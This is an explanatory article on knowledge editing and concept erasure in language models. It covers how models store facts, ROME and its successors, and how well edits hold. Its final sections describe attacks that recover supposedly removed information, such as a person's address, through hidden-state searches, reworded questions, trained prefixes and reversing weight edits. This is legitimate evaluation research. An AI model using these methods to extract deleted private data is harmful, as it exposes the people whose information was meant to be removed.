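# Knowledge editing and concept erasure: changing a fact's value versus removing the information

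## How a language model holds a fact

Knowledge editing and concept erasure are methods for changing the information stored in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Knowledge editing gives the model a new answer to a question. Concept erasure and the closely related method of unlearning aim to remove the old answer so that no usable form of it remains. People easily confuse editing and erasure because both tend to start with a complaint that a chatbot gave an answer it should not have given.

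On 15 September 2026, the chatbot DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office on 20 July. The error appears in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on a ten-week test of five chatbots by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. Full Fact's *Andy Burnham's first Labour Party conference speech as PM* gives the date Burnham took office. Such errors arise because a model learns from text that stops at a cutoff date, and web search only partly fills that gap. In the trial described in Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, Claude gave outdated answers even with search switched on.

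The other complaint is a hypothetical but ordinary one. A private person finds that a chatbot outputs her home address when given her name, because a page in its training data contained it.

The complaint about the prime minister includes the new answer, and the model needs to forget very little to fix it. Starmer held the office until July, so a good model should still name him when asked about the spring of 2026. The woman wants her address removed and has no new answer to replace it. If the developer makes the model recite a different street, the model may still give the true one when somebody words the question differently, and the false one may be a stranger's home.

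Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer). An edit keeps s and r and replaces o with a new value o*, Andy Burnham. The address is also a triple, but there is no o* to replace its old value. Whether a developer can meet either request depends on where the triple is stored in the model, which is less clear-cut than the notation suggests.

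### Weights and representations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that researchers used for much of the early work on factual recall, has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. For each new text, a model uses its weights to compute a vector for each token at each layer, and these vectors are called representations.

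The difference affects what a developer can promise. If someone alters the vector for a woman's name at layer 20 to remove all information about her street, the weights that produced the vector remain unchanged. The alteration has to run every time the model runs, and anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the vector it receives. For one token, leaving out some scaling steps:

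h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the representation after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the contribution of attention, and m(ℓ) is that of the feed-forward part (often called the MLP). Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Only attention moves information between token positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. It has many parallel units called heads. The feed-forward part works on each position alone and has the form m = W₂ σ(W₁u), where u is the incoming vector and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of W₁ responds to some pattern in u, and the matching column of W₂ is what the layer adds when that pattern is present.

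This is why many researchers describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2024) traces this reading through several earlier studies. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example. At the token "Jordan", the model combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single feature for Michael Jordan, and the weights leading out of that feature add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the vector. The example is idealised partly because models represent far more features than they have neurons, so one feature usually spreads over many neurons.

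### The usual account of recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard description of what happens next. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model goes through three steps. Early feed-forward layers add many things associated with the company to the vector at the last token of the subject, "Beats Music". Information about the relation, ownership, then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute, Apple, from the subject vector.

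The researchers tested the steps by disabling parts of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. To see what the subject vector contained, they converted it into a ranking of vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached half in the later layers. Switching off ten early feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion into words is only approximate, particularly in the early layers, but the approximation is unlikely to explain a drop as large as 88%.

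Enrichment adds much more to the subject vector than the answer. When attention extracted the right attribute, that attribute was on average about 1,000th in the vector's ranking of words, and attention moved it to the top. At least one attention sublayer did this in 68.2% of the queries.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had reached a similar place by another road, which they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, so that the probability of "Seattle" dropped. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer that its restoration brings back:

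IE = P(o | noise, state restored) − P(o | noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues conjectured from this that middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject, and that any one of those layers could store a given fact equally well. They tested this by rewriting one feed-forward matrix with a rank-one edit.

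Several attention heads together read out a fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorts the heads that contribute to the answer in prompts of the form "s plays the sport of" into three kinds. Subject heads extract attributes of the athlete regardless of the question. Relation heads raise the scores of many sports without favouring the right one, and mixed heads do both. The answer comes from the sum of these contributions, so removing any one head need not remove the answer.

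### One fact in several places

This account is an approximation, and the evidence against taking it literally has grown. Some of that evidence was in the original study, where Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights encoded the link between subject and attribute. A fact can therefore be stored partly in attention, rather than only in the feed-forward layers as the account assumes.

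The relative contribution of attention and feed-forward layers also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models behaved as expected, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the earliest feed-forward layers. Each experiment used only 100 facts, and two of the three methods disagreed about the Qwen models until a blunter intervention resolved the disagreement. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that later feed-forward layers in multilingual models help to extract the answer, and concluded that editing methods should target those layers as well.

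A model can often retrieve the same fact through more than one set of layers, which makes the fact harder to remove. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the layers under test the vectors for Merkel and all the other layers the vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the layers under test were enough. Across 2,000 facts for each model, the smallest set averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. They then searched deeper in the network and found a different set that was also enough for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

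Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific feed-forward layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", but they say it is unclear whether a model ever uses the spare routes when nobody interferes with it. Those routes hardly matter when changing the prime minister, as long as the model gives the new answer, but they matter a great deal when removing the address, because somebody may well interfere with the model to recover it.

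The heads and neurons a model uses to recall a fact also depend on how the question is asked. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested models on facts such as (France, capital-of, Paris) using open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice and statements to verify. They searched for small sets of heads and neurons needed only for one pairing of a fact with a format, and found such sets in all four models they examined. In a test on the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the set for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

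The search favors separate sets, so it shows that they exist but not how much the formats share. It also covers only facts that the models could recall reliably. A second result, from across the training of OLMo-3-7B, does not depend on the search. In 47.9% of the cases that could test for a common store, the model could already retrieve a fact in one format but not in another, although a common store would have supplied it in both.

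Switching off the components specific to a question format does less damage when the model writes out its reasoning. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, doing so reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% on direct answers, but by only 12% to 30% when the model reasoned step by step first. Similarly, a developer trying to remove an address could stop the model from answering a direct question, yet the model might still reveal the street when given a true-or-false question or asked to reason step by step.

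*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), by contrast, reports single neurons in early layers that each act as an access point to one entity. Suppressing such a neuron produces something like amnesia for that entity, and activating it can bring back facts about the entity. The effect is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models studied. This is compatible with scattered storage, because suppressing the neuron blocks access to everything about the person at once but leaves the weights in later layers unchanged, so the address would still be stored there.

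These are all open models, and small by 2026 standards. No one knows how far the details carry over to the largest chatbots, though bigger models probably have at least as many spare routes.

### Probes, fine-tuning and mutual information

A model's failure to answer one question is weak evidence that it lacks the fact, so researchers also use probes, which are small predictors trained on the model's representations. They run the model on many inputs, save the vector at a chosen layer, label each vector with the property of interest (say, the sport an athlete plays) and fit a simple classifier to part of the data. If the classifier does well on the rest, the vectors contain information about the property. A very simple classifier is often enough. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes work in which feed-forward layers turn an athlete's name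 into a representation from which a linear function can read the sport. The model itself may not use the information that a probe finds. When a probe fails, a different kind of predictor might still succeed.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A developer shows the model prompts with the wanted answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The developer may adjust all the weights or, as in LoRA, keep them fixed and train a small addition to them. Fine-tuning can make Andy Burnham the model's answer, or make the model less likely to give an address. An adversary can also use it afterwards to test whether the address can be recovered.

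Mutual information puts a number on how much one thing tells about another. Suppose all that matters about the address is whether the woman lives north or south of the river, and that to an outsider both are equally likely. Call the side Y. The outsider's uncertainty, the entropy H(Y), is exactly one bit. If the outsider observes something Z, such as the model's answer or one of its vectors, the mutual information is the uncertainty that Z removes:

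I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

When a question has two equally likely answers, an answer that is always right carries one bit. So does one that is always wrong, because anyone who knows it is wrong can reverse it. An answer that is right three times in four carries about 0.19 bits. Under suppression, the model always declines to answer, so its output carries no information about the fact, but a vector inside the model may still carry the full bit.

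A probe can miss information that a vector contains. Suppose a vector has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the woman lives in the north when the entries match and in the south when they differ. The vector determines which, so the mutual information is one bit. But the best-fitting logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives north a probability of one half in every case. This is why the guarantees of concept erasure are based on guardedness, which is always relative to a stated class of predictors.

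Applying the measure to one real fact takes care, because where the woman lives is fixed, and a fixed quantity has no entropy. One has to imagine training the model in a world where she lived across the river and ask whether the weights would differ. The formal test for removal from weights is based on this idea.

### Three uses of "concept erasure"

Researchers use the term "concept erasure" for three different operations. In its oldest use, it means transforming vector representations so that a given class of predictors can no longer predict a concept, such as a person's gender, from them. Other researchers use it for changing a language model's weights so that the model stops producing knowledge of a topic. In work on image generators, it means changing a text-to-image model so that it no longer draws something, such as a certain painter's style, and researchers test this by checking what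 appears in the pictures.

From here on, "concept erasure" on its own has the first meaning, and "unlearning" refers to the operation on a language model's weights. Image generators are named explicitly whenever they are meant. The word "erasure" is also ambiguous, because Zhang and colleagues count it as one setting of knowledge editing, alongside insertion and modification. A method labelled "erasure" may therefore only change which answer the model gives.

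## Replacing a fact's value: how knowledge editing works

An edit changes the object of a (subject, relation, object) triple, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o*). The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as a change from t to t*. The notation doesn't include a date, so an edit that makes Andy Burnham prime minister does nothing to keep Keir Starmer as the right answer for earlier months.

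*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) expresses the general aim as two losses balanced by a weight λ. One loss is small when the edited model gives the new value, and the other is small when its remaining answers stay the same. Neither loss measures how much of the old value is left. The old value is often missing from the input too. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the input to ROME, the best-known editing method, includes the desired new output and a prompt made of the subject s and relation r. Researchers use the old value mainly when they score the result.

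### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Most scoring of edits follows the pattern Meng and colleagues set with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They chose false statements because a model gives them low probability before the edit, so any success must come from the edit.

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new value is more probable than the old one, P(o*) > P(o), on the edit's own prompt. Generalization is the same measure on rephrased prompts. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects where P(o) > P(o*), using subjects for which the old value is true. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. A method that removed "Paris" from the model would fail this test.

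Another common test set, zsRE, consists of ordinary questions. An edit succeeds only if o* is the model's top prediction, and locality is tested on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues found that this locality test hardly detects damage. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered the locality score from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact.

### Deriving the ROME update

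ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites one matrix in one layer, the second feed-forward matrix. This is W₂ in the formula m = W₂σ(W₁u), written W from here on. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) had assigned a key to each neuron, but Meng and colleagues treat the whole vector σ(W₁u) as one key k, and the product Wk as its value v. W is then a linear associative memory, a matrix that returns roughly the stored value when multiplied by a stored key. They took the update rule from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which set out to change one rule in one layer of an image generator with as little interference as possible.

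Let the columns of K be the stored keys and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit, so that W minimises ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The editor wants a new matrix W' that fits the old pairs as well as possible and returns v* for the key k* exactly:

minimise ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k* = v*

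The standard tool for a constraint like this is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ with as many entries as v*:

L = ½‖W'K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W'k* − v*)

Setting the derivative with respect to W' to zero gives

W' K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the original W cancels the term V Kᵀ. With C = K Kᵀ, what remains is

(W' − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ

C is symmetric. If it is also invertible, multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right yields the closed form:

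W' = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint gives Wk* + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = v*. Since (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, one can divide by it:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

V no longer appears in the equation, so the editor doesn't need a list of what the layer stores. The equation still depends on the keys K through C. Nobody has a full list of the keys either, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the layer's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

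The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank-one" means. (This pattern can give away which layer somebody edited, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows.) Its effect on any other key k follows directly:

W'k = Wk + g(k)(v* − Wk*), where g(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

At k*, the factor g is 1 and the output becomes v*. The output does not change for keys with g = 0, and for keys with g between 0 and 1 it shifts in proportion to g. This is how an edit also affects subjects with similar keys.

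### Finding the key and the value

The key comes from the subject alone. Meng and colleagues put about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, run the model on each, record σ(W₁u) at the last token of the name, and take the average as k*.

The value comes from an optimisation that leaves all weights fixed. They replace the layer's output at the last subject token with a free vector z and adjust z by gradient descent to minimise

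average of −log P(o* | prefix + prompt) + D_KL(P_z ‖ P)

The average runs over the random prefixes. In the second term, P_z and P are the model's predictions for a prompt of the form "Eiffel Tower is a", with and without the replacement, and D_KL measures the difference between them. This term is included because the model uses the same key for every question about the tower, so a poor choice of z could make it stop identifying the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The old value appears in neither term. Its probability on the edited prompt falls because the probabilities must sum to one.

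Because the key belongs to the subject, an edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

On CounterFact, ROME did much better than the alternatives of its time at combining generalization with locality. These are the scores for single edits to GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

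| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained network that proposes weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The scores don't show how narrowly the new value sometimes beats the old one. After a ROME edit, the new value's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit's own prompt, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. In a sample of generated text, a model edited to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine also credited him with inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims with no basis in evidence.

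### A memory with three keys

A very small example shows what the update does and does not touch. Let the value Paris be the vector (1, 0) and Rome the vector (0, 1). The memory has three orthonormal keys (each of length one, at right angles to the others):

- "Eiffel Tower" has the key (1, 0, 0) and gives Paris.
- "Colosseum" has the key (0, 1, 0) and gives Rome.
- "the tower Gustave Eiffel built" has the key (0, 0, 1) and gives Paris.

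Each column of W is then the value for one key. Written row by row,

W = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0]]

and C = K Kᵀ is the identity matrix I. Now edit "Eiffel Tower" to Rome, so k* = (1, 0, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The denominator of Λ is 1, and

Λ = v* − Wk* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

Adding Λk*ᵀ changes only the first column:

W' = [[0, 0, 1], [1, 1, 0]]

After the edit, the model gives Rome as the location of the "Eiffel Tower" and still places the Colosseum in Rome. The edit satisfies its constraint exactly and leaves the outputs for all other keys unchanged. But "the tower Gustave Eiffel built" still gives Paris. The objective fixes the output for one key and has no term for removing other copies of the old value. The remaining copy is even among the associations that the objective is meant to preserve.

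Real keys overlap more than these do. If the key for the description had an inner product of one half with the key for the name, and C were still I, the edit would have moved the description's output from (1, 0) to (½, ½), halfway between the cities. This overlap is one reason an edit can carry over to wordings nobody listed. It is also a reason to be careful with generalization scores, because typical paraphrases keep the subject's name. "What sport does Michael Jordan play?" and "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" lead to nearly the same key, so passing both is little evidence that the edit carries over to "the most famous Chicago Bulls player".

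A second edit, to the key for the description, would remove the last Paris from this matrix, but the editor has to know that the key exists. In a real model, the editor would also have to deal with the other layers and attention heads that can supply the same fact.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to store thousands at once. MEMIT drops the exact constraint and minimises one sum of squared errors over the old pairs and the new ones together. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ is the error that the old matrix makes on them, the change to W is

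Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ has the same role as C, but it is multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old associations count. In the three-key memory with C₀ = I, this formula would change the value for "Eiffel Tower" only to (½, ½), because the pair (Eiffel Tower, Paris) is one of the old associations and counts as much as the new one.

MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by spreading each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It starts at the lowest layer and remeasures the gap after changing each one. The change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and the change to layer 8 all that is left. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 96.7%, generalization was 89.7%, and locality was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% in the unedited model. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced efficacy to 21.0% and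 locality to 0.9%.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turned preservation from a term in a sum into a condition. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia triples in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P with PK₀ = 0. Any change of the form ΔP then leaves those outputs exactly as they were:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Within that limit, AlphaEdit fits the new values and avoids disturbing earlier edits, whose keys form the matrix K_p:

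Δ_AlphaEdit = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In practice the zero is approximate, because Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01 as empty. When they edited 2,000 CounterFact facts into LLaMA 3 8B in successive batches, efficacy was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Locality still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, perhaps because the guarantee covers only the sampled keys.

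AlphaEdit's guarantee can preserve the old value even when someone wants it removed. If the sample of preserved facts happened to include "the tower Gustave Eiffel built", the method would, by construction, preserve that phrase's association with Paris.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that all these methods are versions of a single objective, with a weight λ₁ on the new pairs and λ₂ on the old ones. The solution becomes ROME's exact constraint as λ₁ goes to infinity, and AlphaEdit's projection as λ₂ goes to infinity. The objective has no term that penalizes the old value, whatever the weights.

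### How editing stands in 2025 and 2026

These locate-then-edit methods are still central to the field, and much of the recent work tries to keep them working over long series of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that editing GPT-J one fact at a time, with ROME or MEMIT, steadily lowered its scores on neighbouring facts. *BetaEdit* (2026) tests its method on up to 10,000 sequential edits, and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) makes the target changes sparse so that edits overlap less.

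Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, independently confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits. But at 5,000 edits, efficacy in LLaMA 3 8B had dropped from 99.3% to 49.0%. The unedited model scored 7.8% on this test because it favours the old value, so a score near 50% looks more like a random choice between the two values than a return to the old one. By 10,000 edits, efficacy was back up to 69.4% in LLaMA 3 8B and 97.8% in GPT-J, but Suresh and Hariharan cannot say whether the recovery is real.

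They also found that the method worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but reached only 45.3% efficacy on Gemma-2-2B. They tentatively attribute this to Gemma-2 rescaling the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks the update's assumption of linearity. More worryingly, the edited models often wrote incoherent text even where their scores matched the original paper. The researchers could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

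Liu and colleagues report that AlphaEdit breaks down earlier, after about 2,000 edits to the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 8B. On the same model, solving for all 10,000 edits jointly still worked. They attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift. In the worst case, the drift grows linearly if each edit ignores earlier ones, grows logarithmically if the method takes past keys into account, and stays bounded if all edits are solved jointly. They derive a sequential update that equals the joint solution at every step, apart from rounding errors. If others can replicate the result, the limit on the number of edits may come more from how sequential methods account for earlier edits than from editing itself.

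Earlier papers reported success rates of about 96% for knowledge editing, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found much lower rates when they gave edited models ordinary questions that the same models had got wrong before the edit. Average success across six methods was 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, with one edit at a time. Two methods that add memory modules, GRACE and WISE, lower that average. ROME reached 58.5%, and a simple form of fine-tuning reached 61.1%. With 1,000 edits in sequence, average success fell to around 10%.

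Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing, a test method in which the researcher supplies the correct beginning of the answer before the model predicts each new token. A model that would have started with "Keir" is given "Andy" and only has to continue with "Burnham". Many older tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides any errors the model would have made next. Some newer work has changed this practice. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure.

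Free generation does not fix how success is defined, however. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out that the widely used efficacy score only compares the loss on the new value with the loss on the old one for the same input, so an edit passes if the new value is more probable than the old one. An edit can therefore get a perfect score even if the old value is still a close second on that prompt, or still the model's first answer on another.

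## What remains of the old value after an edit

Researchers have tested how much of the old value remains after an edit by searching the model's hidden states, asking it the question in other ways, and trying to undo the edit in the weights.

### Hidden states and rephrased questions

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used editing methods to delete facts from GPT-J. In their main experiment, a ROME edit trained the model to answer "dummy" in place of the old value for 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and that had one-token answers. They then attacked the edited model and counted an attack as successful if the old answer was among 20 candidates. They had reason to allow 20 candidates, because some attackers can check their guesses, as with passwords, and a person who has asked for her address to be removed would not want it to appear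 even on a list of 20.

Two of the attacks used the logit lens, which multiplies the vector at an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into scores for words. The first collected the top-ranked words from several layers and found the old answer in 37% of cases. The second collected the words whose probability rose or fell most between one layer and the next, because the probability of a suppressed answer often rises in the middle layers and falls before the end. It found the old answer in 38% of cases, and in 18% when allowed a single guess. For a third attack, which needed no access to the model's internals, Patil and colleagues had another model reword the question and then sampled answers to the new wordings. This attack found the old answer 29% of the time.

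They then tried to close these gaps by changing what the edit optimises. The best defence made the logit-lens predictions at intermediate layers as close to uniform as possible, which cut the success rates of the two hidden-state attacks to 1.7% and 2.4%. The rephrasing attack still succeeded 28% of the time. A defence designed only against the first hidden-state attack reduced its success rate to 4.4%, but the second still found 20% of the answers. Including paraphrases in the edit helped only when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases. More aggressive edits made the rephrasing attack less successful but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

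A "dummy" answer is an unusual new value. Patil and colleagues also tested ordinary replacement, in which ROME gives the model a plausible false answer. The hidden-state attacks then found the old value more than 99% of the time on CounterFact, but only 21% and 45% of the time on zsRE. These results differ too much for any of them to serve as a general rate. Some successes may also be guesses. If the question is which continent a place is in, a list of 20 candidates of the right kind will include the old answer even if the model no longer stores it.

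### Contexts that bring the old answer back

An edited model may also give its old answer without any search through candidates. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new value when asked directly but the old value when certain text comes before the question. They used three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary of the old value, the old value repeated, and a question that contains it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

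The table shows how often, as a percentage, the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 8B returned to the old answer. PMET is another method that edits weights. The efficacy scores come from the Wikipedia condition.

| Method | Efficacy | Old answer after Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
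| ROME | 100.0 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which such a text had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The rates in the table therefore apply to facts known to be susceptible and are not base rates. The selection did not use AlphaEdit or PMET, so their high rates show that the weakness carries over from one method to another.

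Xie and colleagues ran the model with and without the added text, then copied vectors from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. At the last token of the subject, the copied vectors had an effect mainly in the early layers, where they suppressed the new value but hardly strengthened the old one. At the last token of the prompt, they had an effect mainly in the later layers, where they made the old answer more probable than the new one.

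The logit lens showed that, at that last position, feed-forward layers lowered the probability of the old answer, while certain later attention layers raised it. Xie and colleagues then switched off the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer. In LLaMA 3 8B edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore cause part of the return, but the old answer remained more probable than the new one even without them.

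This fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that attention can store part of a fact, since ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward matrices. But the added text names or describes the old value, so a head could instead be copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues also split the heads' output matrices into separate directions and found some that translate into the old answer. This doesn't establish whether the heads store the old answer or copy it, because they picked the directions that did most to raise its probability, and a copying head would have such directions too.

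Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, largely avoid this problem by using the same prefix for every fact. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors, placed before the question, to bring back the old answers to 1,000 edited facts. They then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts, so the prefix could not contain the test answers. The model's weights stayed fixed. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model with the prefix gave the same first token as the original model in 80.1% of cases. With a prefix made of ordinary tokens, which anyone could paste into a chat window, the figure was 49.0%.

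Training the prefix takes more access than using it. Baser and colleagues needed the old answers to the training facts, and for the vector version they also needed the original model. But someone with a finished text prefix only needs to be able to send prompts.

The same technique raised factual recall in unedited models by an average of 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting, so the prefix probably works in part by improving recall in general, not only by undoing the edit. Some of the recovered answers could also be good guesses, since a French-sounding name is a clue to a person's mother tongue. Guessing seems unlikely to explain most of an 80% recovery rate, but measuring its contribution would require a comparison with a model that never learned the facts.

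### Undoing an edit in the weights

Someone who has the weights can go further. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* assumes access to only the edited model, without the original matrix or any information about which fact changed.

They first tried to read the new value from the edited matrix. They made 600 edited versions of the matrix, each with a known new value, and inserted them into the model one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input. They then trained the other weights in that layer until the model produced each matrix's new value. On ROME edits it had not seen, the trained model named the new value in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 96.5% for LLaMA 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. ROME evidently writes the new value into the matrix very strongly. That strength also makes the edit easy to undo, though this test does not measure what remains of the old value.

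The method for undoing it is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The researchers dropped the first k pieces and kept the rest. They tested this on 310 ROME edits per model and counted a success when the next token matched the original model's. All figures except the number of pieces are in per cent:

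| Model | Old output restored after dropping one piece | Best result | Pieces dropped for best result | New value still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

ROME's rank-one update explains why this works. If û is the vector C⁻¹k* scaled to length one, and the column vector c absorbs everything else, then

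W' = W + cûᵀ

When c is large, the added term dominates the matrix, so the first piece of the decomposition is close to that term and v₁ is nearly û. The cosine similarity between the first piece and ROME's update, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in LLaMA 3 8B. In LLaMA, the edit spreads over several of the leading pieces, so more than one is needed, while one is enough for GPT-2 XL.

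Dropping the first piece is the same as multiplying W' by (I − v₁v₁ᵀ). If v₁ equals û, this gives

W'(I − ûûᵀ) = W(I − ûûᵀ) + cûᵀ(I − ûûᵀ) = W(I − ûûᵀ)

The second term vanishes because ûᵀû = 1, so the new value is gone and the original matrix remains with one input direction deleted. This matrix returns the old value to the extent that the subject's key k* lies outside the deleted direction. If the key lay entirely along û, as it does in the three-key memory, the repaired matrix would return nothing for that subject, and the old answer would have to come from other layers or from attention. A successful reversal therefore shows that the edited model as a whole can still produce the old answer, but not that the edited matrix alone still holds it.

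The repair also restores more than the top answer. The divergence between the model's predictions and the original model's fell from 6.0 to about 0.01 on GPT-2 XL, and from 10.1 to 0.6 on LLaMA 3 8B.

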